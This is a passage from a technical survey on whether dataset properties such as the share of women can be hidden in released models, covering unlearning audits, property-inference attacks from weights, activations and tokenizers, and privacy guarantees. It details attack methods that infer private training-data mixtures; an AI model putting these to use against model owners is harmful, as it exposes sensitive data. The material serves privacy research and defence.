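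Mohanty, Tang and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Learning What to Forget* (September 2026). The internal representations of text in such models don't follow normal distributions, so Mohanty and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate $\log\big(p_1(x)/p_2(x)\big)$ for each text $x$ and deleted the texts with the highest values. They proved that ranking by the true value of this quantity is the best choice for any fixed number of deletions. On newsgroup posts, with the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting the 24% of unwanted posts with the highest estimates and then retraining was enough to bring the model halfway to one that had never seen any. Random deletion required 62%. With SalUn in place of retraining, the difference was small, 36% against 40%. Mohanty and colleagues set a generous limit on the damage to the model, accepting any result in which perplexity on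 the wanted texts, a measure of how badly a model predicts them, rose by a factor of no more than 5.6.

This definition suits a ratio poorly because it gives a higher $\alpha$ to data that overshoots the target. Suppose $p_1$ has two men for every woman, $p_2$ is balanced, and the two populations differ in no other way. The divergence between them is 0.057, so an owner who wants a larger $\alpha$ has to overshoot. At 40% men, $\alpha$ is 0.145 and $\beta$ is only 0.020, which looks like a good tradeoff. But an owner who started with two women for every man would overshoot to 60% men, so the new majority would reveal the old one, as with the DPO models that overshot their target.

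Selectively deleting the men who least resemble the average woman also leaves men who resemble her unusually closely, and the effect grows with the number deleted. An attacker could try to use this to estimate the original number of men. Random deletion, the inefficient baseline in these experiments, is the right method for hiding a ratio because it leaves an ordinary sample of men. Allouah and colleagues judged forgetting by how badly the model performed on the unwanted data, and they leave tests of privacy to future work.

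### What language models keep

Retraining a large language model is so expensive that owners mostly use approximate methods, with no proof that they work. Studies from 2026 fairly consistently find that these methods change a model's outputs more than the information stored in it.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested several methods on two standard benchmarks, one about fictitious authors and the other about news articles and the Harry Potter books. Scores based on the models' outputs suggested success, but the internal representations still carried information about which texts the models were supposed to have forgotten. To measure it, write $Y$ for whether a text was in the set to be forgotten, $B$ for its representation in the original model and $U$ for its representation in the edited one. The information in the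 original model splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}$$

$I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$ is information that only the original model has, so the edit has removed it. $I_{\cap}$ is information that both models share, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge. Models with more of it were more vulnerable to known attacks. Goel and colleagues suggest that a value near zero might serve as a certificate of unlearning. That seems too hopeful, because their estimate is only a lower bound on $I_{\cap}$. A high estimate therefore proves that information remains, but a low one may only mean that the estimate falls well below the true value.

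Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested unlearning on personal details instead of general knowledge. They invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers, trained a model to memorise them, and used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of these people's details. An auditor with full access to the edited models could often recover the details, even from models that gave only nonsense when asked for them. Hu and colleagues also found that a weakness known from research on forgotten facts barely affected forgotten personal details. They warn against assuming that results for one kind of information hold for another, so results for facts or personal details may not hold for a statistical property such as a ratio.

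Other studies show that material related to a deleted item also matters. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model that no longer states a fact can often still infer it from related facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten content tends to return when the owner later fine-tunes the model on harmless data, which ideally wouldn't happen with a retrained model. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), language models that had unlearned one text could still answer questions about similar ones. In all but one case, they did worse than before the unlearning, but better than before learning any of those texts.

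That last result is most like the case of a ratio, since a ratio also depends on many similar records. But it may not be a failure, because a model retrained without the deleted text would also answer those questions if the similar texts were still in the training data.

### The dispute over the word

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what "unlearning" means, and researchers disagree. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for removing only the effect of the listed examples, and "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind that the examples represent. In their illustration, the owner of a shape-recognition model wants to remove one star and two circles from what it has learned. The training data contain many other circles but hardly any other stars. After untraining, the model still recognises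 circles, because it could have learned them from the other examples, but it no longer recognises the star. After unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars.

Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in the training set $D$ that show some behaviour, and let $S$ be the few of them that the owner supplies. Unlearning should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$. In the special case where $S = S^{\text{full}}$, this is the same as unlearning $S$ alone. Triantafillou and colleagues call this definition a sketch, because a few examples don't determine which behaviour the owner has in mind.

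Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and would rename the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They object to the broader use because someone has to decide what it covers. For example, a request to forget Stephen King might refer to the facts of his life, his novels, or the films based on them. Both groups agree on the main practical point, that the deletion of listed data should be judged by comparison with a retrained model.

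Hiding a ratio fits neither definition, since no set of records corresponds to a ratio. Deleting all the women changes the ratio to zero rather than removing it, and Suri and Evans found zero especially easy to detect. The ratio also doesn't determine which records to delete, since the owner can delete any 5,000 of the 10,000 men, as long as they are picked at random.

Yoon and colleagues discuss an influence that is nearly as diffuse. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and later makes the model refuse those particular problems. Training on the solutions may still have made the model better at mathematics in general. Yoon and colleagues argue that this skill should disappear too, unless a model retrained without the solutions would also have it. A mathematics test can reveal the skill directly, whereas the share of women usually shows up only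 as small shifts in many answers.

### Comparing the model before and after

Deleting a record can also expose it. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) gives a simple example. Suppose an attacker can extract the sum of all the training records from a model. If the owner then deletes one record, even perfectly, the attacker can recover it by extracting the new sum and subtracting it from the old one.

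Real models also leak information about their training records, though less precisely. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) compared the predictions of models before and after deletion on five datasets. In several cases, the comparison was better than an ordinary membership attack at revealing whether a given record had been in the training set. It also worked when the owner deleted a group of records together. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that access to both versions of the model also makes it easier to identify the records that the owner kept.

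The same subtraction can reveal a ratio that neither version reveals alone. Suppose an attacker can learn only the average height of the people in a model's training data. The attacker knows that the men are on average 13 cm taller than the women, but not the average height of either group, so they can't infer the share of men from an overall average of 173.7 cm. The owner then deletes men's records until there are as many men as women, and the average falls by 2.17 cm. The attacker can divide 2.17 by 13 to find that the share of men fell by about 1/6. If they also know that the new share is 1/2, they can add the two fractions to find that the old share was 2/3.

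If an edit uses only the old weights and independent random numbers, then by the data-processing inequality, someone with both versions of the model can learn no more about the training data than they could from the old version alone. Record deletion uses the training data again, so the new version can reveal more. In this respect, methods such as property unlearning are safer than deletion when their meta-classifier is built from public data.

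A model's owner may want a visible difference between versions as proof of deletion. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that people who ask for deletion should get evidence that it happened. The evidence is that the edited model assigns the deleted texts a much lower probability than the original did, while the probability of the retained texts stays about the same. They judged eleven unlearning methods on whether they forget the data, keep other abilities, avoid leaking which data the owner deleted, and provide this evidence. None did all four. They point out that the owner has both models and an attacker may have only the new one, so the difference may be visible to the owner but not to the attacker. Once a company has published the old model, anyone can compare the two and check whether the difference is larger for men's records than for women's.

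### How far the comparison with ratios goes

The finding that carries over best is that researchers who tested only outputs repeatedly judged an edit successful when the information was still in the model. There is no reason to expect output tests to be more reliable for ratios. Huang and colleagues' steered language models had the same weakness.

Studies of facts can't settle whether a ratio is easier or harder to remove than a fact, because there are two opposing effects. A ratio may be harder to remove because an attacker needs less information to recover it. Choosing between two ratios takes a single bit, which the attacker can assemble from thousands of weak hints across the weights. A Canadian postcode, with three letters and three digits, is one of about 18 million combinations, so an edit that destroys most of the information may be enough to protect it. But a ratio may also leave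 a fainter trace, which a little noise could cover. Training rewards a language model for memorising a postcode that it has to reproduce, whereas it rewards a classifier for reflecting the share of women only where this improves the answers.

Studying ratios also takes much more computation. With a single edited language model, researchers can measure what remains by comparing thousands of texts it should have forgotten with thousands it should have kept. But that model's training data has only one ratio of women to men, so to find out whether the ratio still shows, researchers need many models trained on different ratios and all edited in the same way.

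This literature offers some support, by analogy, for the weak form of the conjecture, that an edit which stops the attackers it was tested on will leave others able to succeed. It offers much less evidence about the strong form. Approximate methods often leave information behind, but their designers were trying to suppress particular answers efficiently, and a failure to remove everything doesn't show that removal would have ruined the model.

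## What language model weights reveal about training data after further training

Anyone who downloads an open language model gets its weights and its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to process. The base model, the version before fine-tuning, is often public too. Huang and colleagues tested their steered models against two attacks that use only generated text, because nobody had shown any other attack to work on language models. They consider it unclear how Stock and colleagues' defence against attackers who have the weights would carry over to language models. But several groups with other aims, such as auditing models or studying fine-tuning, have found ways to learn about training data from the parts an owner releases.

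### Activations on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning, using text unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

1. They ran both versions on 10,000 web texts and recorded the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
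2. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts.
3. They inserted the average difference into the fine-tuned model at the end of a short prompt and looked at which words the model then predicted.
4. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions.

A model fine-tuned on false baking tips predicted words like "culinary" in step 3. When asked for a joke in step 4, it explained how to bake a cake.

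The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to each model identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method needs the base model. It identifies the topic of the training data rather than proportions within it, and nobody has used it to distinguish data with 30% women from data with 70%.

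Minder and colleagues made the trace much weaker by mixing in other data during the original fine-tuning, not after it. They added web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 web texts reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000 no agent's average grade rose above the level for naming the broad topic. The models also learned the false fact less well, especially the smallest Llama model. Mixing in web text would not hide a ratio, because if 70% of the patients in a dataset are women, 70% still are after the text is added.

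One test did involve two stages of training, general chat training followed by narrow fine-tuning. The agents did about equally well when they compared the final model with the version from before both stages, which shows that the effects of a late, narrow stage can be detected even when the comparison also includes an early, broad one. An owner who wants to hide a property has the opposite order, with the private data first and the alignment training second. The test doesn't show whether the effects of an early stage can still be detected after a later one.

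Minder and colleagues tested the effect of removing the trace by replacing the part of the activations along the difference vector with the base model's values. The models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two of the three got better at predicting unrelated text. So the trace was useful for the task the models had been fine-tuned on. This fits the strong form of the conjecture, although the test covered only one direction in the activations and the fine-tuning data were unusually uniform. When they instead blocked five such directions throughout fine-tuning, a substantial trace remained, and the agent did worse on only one of three models. The models probably learned the same thing along other directions, much as other meta-classifiers still worked on small networks that had been edited to defeat one of them.

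### Texts that explain the change in weights

Training moves the weights in small steps, each of them against the gradient of the loss on some examples. A text that resembles the training data should therefore have a gradient that points, with its sign reversed, from the old weights towards the new ones. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used this to search public text for a substitute for a secret fine-tuning set. With $w_0$ for the base weights, $w_1$ for the fine-tuned weights and $g_x$ for the gradient of the base model's loss on a text $x$, they look for the set of texts $S$ that maximises

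$$-\Big(\sum_{x \in S} g_x\Big) \cdot (w_1 - w_0)$$

The fine-tuned model first labels each candidate text, since the attacker doesn't have the real labels. A method called SELECT then picks texts one at a time so that their combined gradient fits the change in weights. Picking the texts that fit best individually works badly because they tend to be near-copies of each other. To save computing time, SELECT uses only the gradient of the last layer. It also repeats the calculation at points on a straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which stand in for the missing intermediate stages of training.

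To measure success, Morris and colleagues trained new models on 1,000 selected texts and compared them with models trained on random texts and models trained on the real data.

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News), accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
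| General web text, perplexity (lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The selected texts had much of the same effect as the real ones without being very similar to them. On AG News, the measured distance from the real data was 1.07 for the selected texts and 1.11 for random texts. In a separate check, the distance fell to 0.685 when real training examples replaced all the selected texts. An attacker who counted the women in the selected texts might learn more about Wikipedia, where the candidate texts came from, than about the private data.

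Morris and colleagues did not test whether later training hides the trace. Their closest experiment compared optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. When the target model was trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the substitute data gave a perplexity of 2.44 instead of 2.15, against 3.42 for random data. The shrinking seems to have erased a little of the trace, but this too happened during the original fine-tuning.

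### From weights to proportions

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) turned the same idea into an attack very close to white-box property inference. The attacker has the base and fine-tuned weights and 2,500 labelled examples, split equally among the categories of interest. At 15 points between the two sets of weights, the attacker measures how strongly each example's gradient would have pulled the model towards its final state, and averages the results by category. The attacker then uses a small neural network to convert these averages into estimated proportions, having trained it on shadow models fine-tuned on known mixtures. The experiments used 32 shadow models for each test.

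The target models were versions of BERT and GPT-2, each fine-tuned on 5,000 texts from one of four datasets. The attack's average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal proportions. A simpler attack, which checks how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions on each example, had errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points.

Individual results differed widely from the averages. For GPT-2 on sentence pairs that agree, conflict or are neutral, the simpler attack had an error of 21.4 points, hardly better than the 22.0 for guessing, while the attack on the weights had an error of 10.6. On Yelp reviews, the simpler attack had the lower error, 9.1 points against 12.9. Neither kind of attack was always better, as in Suri and colleagues' tests.

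The proportions of these categories are easy to infer because the categories are the classes in the datasets, such as news topics or review ratings, and a classifier is likely to reflect how common each class was in training. A property that is not a class, such as the share of women among patients, may be harder to infer.

Training for longer on the same data did not hide the mixture. On AG News, the attack's error for GPT-2 was 13.0 points after 9 passes through the data, 14.7 after 12 and 12.4 after 18. Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave open how well the attack would work on models trained in several stages, such as supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training.

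Other work suggests that attackers could learn more from the weights than the data mixture. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) trained classifiers on thousands of LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. From a language model's LoRA, the classifiers predict which data sources its owner used, which is the same method as the meta-classifier attack. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) measured the similarity between the weights of models with a shared base, and found that it fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as the amount of fine-tuning data rose from 10% to 100% of a dataset. Weights may therefore also reveal the size of a training set, which matters for an owner who balances a dataset by deleting records. Different post-training methods also left different patterns in the weights, so an attacker may be able to work out which defence the owner used and copy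 it.

An attacker might skip the shadow models and ask a strong language model to read the weights. In an experiment at MIT, GPT-6 Astra received the middle layers of three small language models as text and named the training language correctly in all six attempts. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and newly trained models of Python, English and Japanese in Latin letters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so its advantage was zero. In the same study, Claude correctly identified which of two fine-tuned models had learned to flatter users in all six attempts, while Astra had failed in all four of its own. These results are too uneven to show how well such attackers can infer a ratio, but tests of future defences should include attackers of this kind.

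### The tokenizer

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in its training text, merges that pair into a new piece, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer needs the ordered list of merges to process new text. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this order reveals the make-up of the tokenizer's training text very precisely.

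At each step $t$, the pair the algorithm chose, $m$, must have been at least as common as every other pair $p$. Let $\alpha_i$ be the unknown share of category $i$, such as French or computer code, and let $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ be how often the pair $p$ occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges. Then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m}^{(t)} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for every } p \ne m$$

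Suppose a gigabyte of English contains "t" followed by "h" 10 million times and never contains a semicolon followed by a line break, while a gigabyte of code contains "th" 2 million times and the semicolon pair 6 million times. If the semicolon pair came first in the merge list, the share of code $c$ must satisfy $6c \ge 10(1-c) + 2c$, so it is at least 71%. If "th" came next, ahead of a pair of empty brackets that occurs 5 million times in the code and never in the English, then $10(1-c) + 2c \ge 5c$, so the share is at most 77%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Because the attacker's samples are not the original text, some of the inequalities will conflict, so Hayase and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that violate them least.

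The table converts their results into typical errors in percentage points.

| Training text of the tokenizer | Error of the attack | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 0.02 | 20 |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 | 20 |
| 5 sources, such as books, Wikipedia and code | 1.3 | 20 |
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 | 12 |
| The same, with the attacker's samples from a different source | 1.7 | 12 |

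The attacker works from the model's tokenizer and needs no weights, base model or queries. Even companies that keep their models closed often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate costs. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes such estimates as a way for outsiders to check closed models for bias.

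Fine-tuning, preference training and property unlearning change the weights and normally leave the tokenizer alone. If $T$ is the tokenizer, $W'$ the edited weights and $b$ the secret property, an attacker who has both still has at least the information in the tokenizer:

$$I(b; W', T) \ge I(b; T)$$

Editing a model's weights cannot remove information about the training data that is stored in other released files. A claim that a released model no longer contains a property therefore has to cover every file in the release.

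A tokenizer can reveal information about the text it was trained on, which may differ from the model's training data. LLaMA's developers reported that books made up 4.5% of the model's training data, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1% for the tokenizer's. Llama 3 took its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5, so those merges reflect OpenAI's data, not Meta's. A hospital that fine-tunes LLaMA on its patients' messages keeps the original tokenizer, which contains nothing about those patients. The leak becomes a problem when an owner builds a tokenizer from the sensitive data, such as customer messages whose mix of languages is a trade secret.

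Such an owner could still edit the tokenizer. Two neighbouring merges that involve entirely different pieces, such as "th" and the semicolon pair, can swap places without changing how the tokenizer cuts any text. The owner could sort all such merges alphabetically and renumber the pieces to match, without reducing the model's accuracy. This would remove only some of the information about the training data, because merges that compete for the same letters have to stay in order and the choice of pieces is also informative. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, an attack that only counted how many pieces belonged to each language was much less precise than theirs but still better than guessing. Replacing the tokenizer completely would require retraining the model to use the new pieces.

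### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested a post-training defence for a language model against an attacker who holds the weights. It is not obvious how such a test would turn out. Write $\Delta_1$ for the change in weights from the private data and $\Delta_2$ for the change from the defence. For an example with gradient $g$, an attack like WARP would measure

$$-g \cdot (\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) = -g \cdot \Delta_1 - g \cdot \Delta_2$$

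Steering pushes models trained mostly on women towards men and the others towards women, so the last term depends on the secret as well. It could cancel the first term or make the two kinds of model easier to tell apart. If the defence instead changed every model in the same way, the last term would be a constant that an attacker could learn to subtract.

A suitable experiment would use the ChatDoctor exchanges with two candidate proportions of women, 30% and 70%, and the same number of records in every training set. The attacker's records would come from different patients than the owner's. After fine-tuning, every model, including the attacker's shadow models, would go through the same defence. The attacker would then train three meta-classifiers, one on gradient measurements like WARP's, one on activation differences and one on the weights. The experiment would also include an attack on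 the outputs for comparison.

The experiment needs two controls. The first is a set of undefended models, which would show whether the attacks work at all, since resisting a weak attack is not evidence that a defence works. The second is a set of models fine-tuned from the start on a fixed number of women and men, which would show the result a successful defence should match. The attacker's true advantage against these models is zero, so a clearly higher measurement would point to a flaw in the experiment, such as shared records.

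To measure an advantage to within about 0.1, the researchers would need about 200 target models for each of the two ratios and 200 shadow models in total, which makes 600 models. At the speeds Huang and colleagues report for fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, training them all would take roughly 3,600 hours on one graphics processor, or about five days on 32.

A first attempt could save compute by using existing models. Biggs and Soro (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, trained 100 GPT-2 models at each of three sizes, with known and varied shares of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. They found that the mixture accounts for part of the variation between the models. Researchers could steer all 100 models of one size to produce the same amount of French, then train a meta-classifier on 80 of them and test how well it estimates the share of French in the original training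 data of the other 20. Repeating this after increasing amounts of further training on one common dataset would also show whether ordinary later training gradually hides the original mixture.

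## What a guarantee against every attacker would require

A generic guarantee, which covers every attacker, requires a proof about all the models that an owner might release, because failed attacks do not show that a model is safe.

### The best attacker's advantage

As before, $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of released models under the two candidate properties. An attacker with a fixed rule answers "1" for some set $S$ of models and "0" for the rest. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the probabilities of $S$ under the two distributions, and its largest possible value is the total variation distance $d$:

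$$\max_A \mathrm{Adv}(A) = \max_S \big|P_1(S) - P_0(S)\big| = d(P_0, P_1)$$

The attacker's best rule is to answer "1" whenever the model is more likely under property 1 than under property 0. Guessing at random some of the time cannot do better, because it only averages over rules that give each model a fixed answer. For example, suppose an edit can produce only three models, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under property 0 and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under property 1. The best attacker answers "1" on seeing the third model and "0" otherwise, which gives an advantage of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

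A generic guarantee therefore requires $d(P_0, P_1) \le \alpha$ for every pair of candidate properties. If attackers can only send queries, $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of the answers they receive. The guarantee must then cover attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers.

A bound on pairs also limits attackers who estimate a ratio directly. Hartmann and colleagues define such an attacker's advantage as the reduction in average error compared with the best guess made without the model. If every ratio from 0 to 1 is equally likely, that guess is one half, which is wrong by 25 percentage points on average. Suppose that no two ratios lead to model distributions more than 0.1 apart. If every model were drawn from the distribution for one fixed ratio, the model would contain no information about the true ratio, and the attacker's average error would be at least 25 points.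 Using the true distributions instead changes that error by at most 10 points, so the attacker's average error is at least 15 points.

### Definitions from privacy research

Pufferfish is a general framework for stating privacy guarantees. The owner lists some secrets, the pairs of secrets that attackers must not be able to tell apart, and the distributions $\theta$ that the data $X$ might come from. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies the definition if, for every such pair $(s_i, s_j)$, every $\theta$ and every set $T$ of outputs,

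$$\Pr[M(X) \in T \mid s_i, \theta] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(X) \in T \mid s_j, \theta] + \delta$$

When $\delta = 0$, seeing the output changes an attacker's odds between the two secrets by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) describes differential privacy as the special case in which the secrets are whole databases and each pair differs in one record.

*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) applied the framework to dataset-level properties and distinguished two goals. Dataset attribute privacy hides a statistic of the actual records. For example, a hospital might want to hide what share of its patients have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the population. Distributional attribute privacy hides a parameter of the population itself. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen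 and Ohrimenko, 2022) proposed a simpler definition of the second goal, called distribution privacy. The owner names pairs of data distributions, and the inequality has to hold for each pair. This definition is the closest match to the distinguishing game of Suri and Evans.

When the candidate values for the population's share are close, random sampling hides which one is correct even without a defence, but it does not hide the sample's own share. In a random sample of 15,000 people, the share of women typically differs from the population's share by about 0.4 percentage points. Even someone who counted the women in the sample would have an advantage of only about 0.1 in telling a population with 50.0% women from one with 50.1%.

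As with certified removal, these definitions cap every attacker's advantage, here at $(e^{\epsilon} - 1 + 2\delta)/(e^{\epsilon} + 1)$, so an advantage of 0.1 corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.2 when $\delta = 0$. But a small advantage does not guarantee a small $\epsilon$. If one released model in ten fully reveals the ratio and the other nine reveal nothing, the best attacker's advantage is only 0.1, yet no $\epsilon$ satisfies the inequality with $\delta = 0$. An owner who could not accept that risk should ask for a small $\epsilon$ and a tiny $\delta$ instead of a small total variation distance.

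The procedures that satisfy these definitions mostly release a few statistics rather than a model. The most general, the Wasserstein mechanism, turns one output distribution into the other while keeping the largest distance that any probability moves as small as possible, and adds noise in proportion to that distance. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four people. The owner publishes how many have one attribute and hides how many have another. People with the hidden attribute have the public one with probability 0.4, and everyone else has it with probability 0.6. No probability has to move further than a count of one person, so noise of scale $1/\epsilon$ is enough, whereas protecting all four people's records as a group requires noise of scale $4/\epsilon$.

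Computing these distances is slow, so Zhang and colleagues also devised faster methods for normally distributed data and for attributes whose dependencies the owner knows. In their own method, Chen and Ohrimenko assume that changing the property shifts the output's distribution without changing its shape, so the noise only has to be large compared with the shift.

One test used five averages and counts from 100 Census records, where the secret was whether 45% or 55% of the people earned more than $50,000. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 reduced an attack's accuracy from 75% to nearly 50%, but the added noise made the statistics almost useless. Even at the weaker setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the combined error was 177 for the basic method and 70 for the best variant, although each of the five numbers lies between 0 and 100.

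### Why protecting each record is not enough

Differential privacy guarantees that replacing one record barely changes the distribution of outputs, with the change bounded by $\epsilon$. For $k$ records the bound grows to $k\epsilon$. Replacing 2,500 women with men turns a set of 7,500 women and 7,500 men into one of 5,000 women and 10,000 men, so a bound of 1 for the whole group requires an $\epsilon$ of 1/2,500, or 0.0004, per record. That bound still allows an attacker an advantage of up to 0.46, and limiting the advantage to 0.1 requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.00008 per record. The allowance $\delta$ also grows with the group, and by the formula in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, a $\delta$ of 0.00001 per record becomes about 0.07 for the group.

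Differential privacy at ordinary settings does not hide aggregate statistics. Suppose the owner publishes the number of women with random noise of about one person, which satisfies differential privacy with $\epsilon = 1$. Readers can't be sure whether the true number is 7,500 or 7,499, but they can tell that it is not 5,000. *QuanText* similarly explains that noise added to many records largely cancels out in a proportion because it averages zero. Suri and Evans point out that most differentially private methods are designed to give aggregate statistics as accurately as possible.

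A group bound is also stricter than the owner needs because it covers every possible change to any 2,500 records, not only a change in the share of women. In Chen and Ohrimenko's experiment at $\epsilon = 1$, group differential privacy had an error of 1,540, compared with 35 for their basic method. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* tried a group bound for deleting records from a classifier of photographs in 100 categories. Accuracy never exceeded 20% in 50 passes through the data, even with an $\epsilon$ of 50, while retraining reached 60% in 34 passes.

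### The limit set by utility

No method can hide a property from everyone if the correct answers depend on it strongly enough. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the correct answers under the two properties, and let $\Delta = \lVert f_0 - f_1 \rVert$ be the distance between them, for instance the root-mean-square difference over a set of test inputs. Suppose the released model $g$ is always within $e$ of the correct answers. If property 0 holds, the triangle inequality gives

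$$\lVert g - f_1 \rVert \ge \lVert f_0 - f_1 \rVert - \lVert g - f_0 \rVert \ge \Delta - e$$

If $\Delta$ is more than $2e$, the right-hand side is more than $e$, so the model is closer to $f_0$ than to $f_1$. The same argument works with the properties reversed. An attacker who knows both sets of correct answers can therefore query the model, check which set its answers are closer to, and identify the property correctly every time. The proof holds however the owner produced $g$, so it covers retrained models as well as edited ones. Real attackers know $f_0$ and $f_1$ only approximately, from models they train themselves.

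Partial hiding has a price too. Whatever model the owner releases, its distances from $f_0$ and $f_1$ add up to at least $\Delta$. If the best attacker's advantage is $\alpha$, the two distributions of models overlap by $1 - \alpha$, and on the overlap the owner pays for both distances. With $e_0$ and $e_1$ for the average errors under the two properties,

$$\frac{e_0 + e_1}{2} \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\Delta}{2}$$

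This loss of accuracy is sometimes trivial. In the earlier example of an income model without sex as an input, the correct prediction for one occupation was 20% or 23.3%, depending on the share of women. A model that always predicts 21.7% hides the difference and is wrong by 1.7 percentage points. Its mean squared error rises by less than 0.2%, and none of its yes-or-no answers change. But if June raises the chance of selling a surfboard to 30% in one hemisphere and lowers it to 10% in the other, a model that hides the hemisphere must be wrong by at least 10 percentage points in one of them.

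For a property like the share of women in the income example, there are good models that don't reveal it. The question is whether editing a trained model can produce one with less compute than retraining.

### Noise on the weights

The most direct edit is to add random noise to the finished weights. Suppose the two properties lead to weights a distance $D$ apart, and the owner adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every weight. Only the noise along the line between the two models hinders an attacker, whose best advantage is

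$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2s}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An advantage of 0.1 requires $s = 3.98D$. Along that one line, noise of about $4D$ may be tolerable. But the owner has added it to all the weights, and for the small digit network that Stock and colleagues used, with 101,770 weights, its total size is $3.98D\sqrt{101{,}770}$, or about $1{,}270D$.

Since training is random, $D$ isn't a single number. The proof allows the owner to compare models in pairs that share the same starting weights and order of training, so that the models in each pair differ only because of the data. If the two models are within $D$ of each other in all but a fraction $\rho$ of the pairs, the advantage is at most $0.1 + \rho$. But even if $D$ is only 1% of the size of the weights, the noise is nearly 13 times as large as the weights.

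A baseline in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* scales the weights down, if necessary, to a total size of $C_0$. No two models can then be more than $2C_0$ apart, so $D$ doesn't have to be estimated. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the baseline adds noise of $9.7C_0$ to every weight. The formula above then limits the advantage to 0.08, while the general conversion from $\epsilon = 1$ gives a looser limit of 0.46, so a published $\epsilon$ can make a method look weaker than it is.

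Chen and Ohrimenko proved that much less noise is enough if the property shifts the output in one known direction and has no other effect. The total noise for the digit network would then be $4D$ instead of $1{,}270D$. But if the property also shifts the weights by $0.1D$ in another direction, in which similarly trained models vary by only $0.02D$, an attacker who looks there has an advantage of 0.99. The owner can add noise in more directions, but has to know that they include every direction the property affects. That is hard to establish, as property unlearning and the five directions that Minder and colleagues blocked both showed.

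### Noisy training on neutral data

Noise does less damage if the owner first brings the two possible models closer together. The owner can do this by continuing to train on neutral data, whose distribution is the same under both candidates, such as public records or 2,000 women and 2,000 men drawn at random from the private data. Suppose each training step halves the distance between any two models and then adds some noise. After ten steps, the original distance has shrunk to $D/1{,}024$, and accumulated noise of $1.24D$ protects as well as noise of $1{,}270D$ did before.

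This shrinking is called contraction, and it depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is bowl-shaped, every step moves all models towards the same lowest point. But a neural network's loss has many valleys, so two models can settle in different ones or even move apart.

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, proved that noise can produce contraction in both cases. In their method, every step follows the gradient, adds Gaussian noise, and pulls the weights back if they leave a ball of radius $R$. For any given dataset, this process converges to a single distribution of models, whatever the starting weights. If $\epsilon_0$ measures how far the model's distribution is from that limit at first, then after $K$ steps

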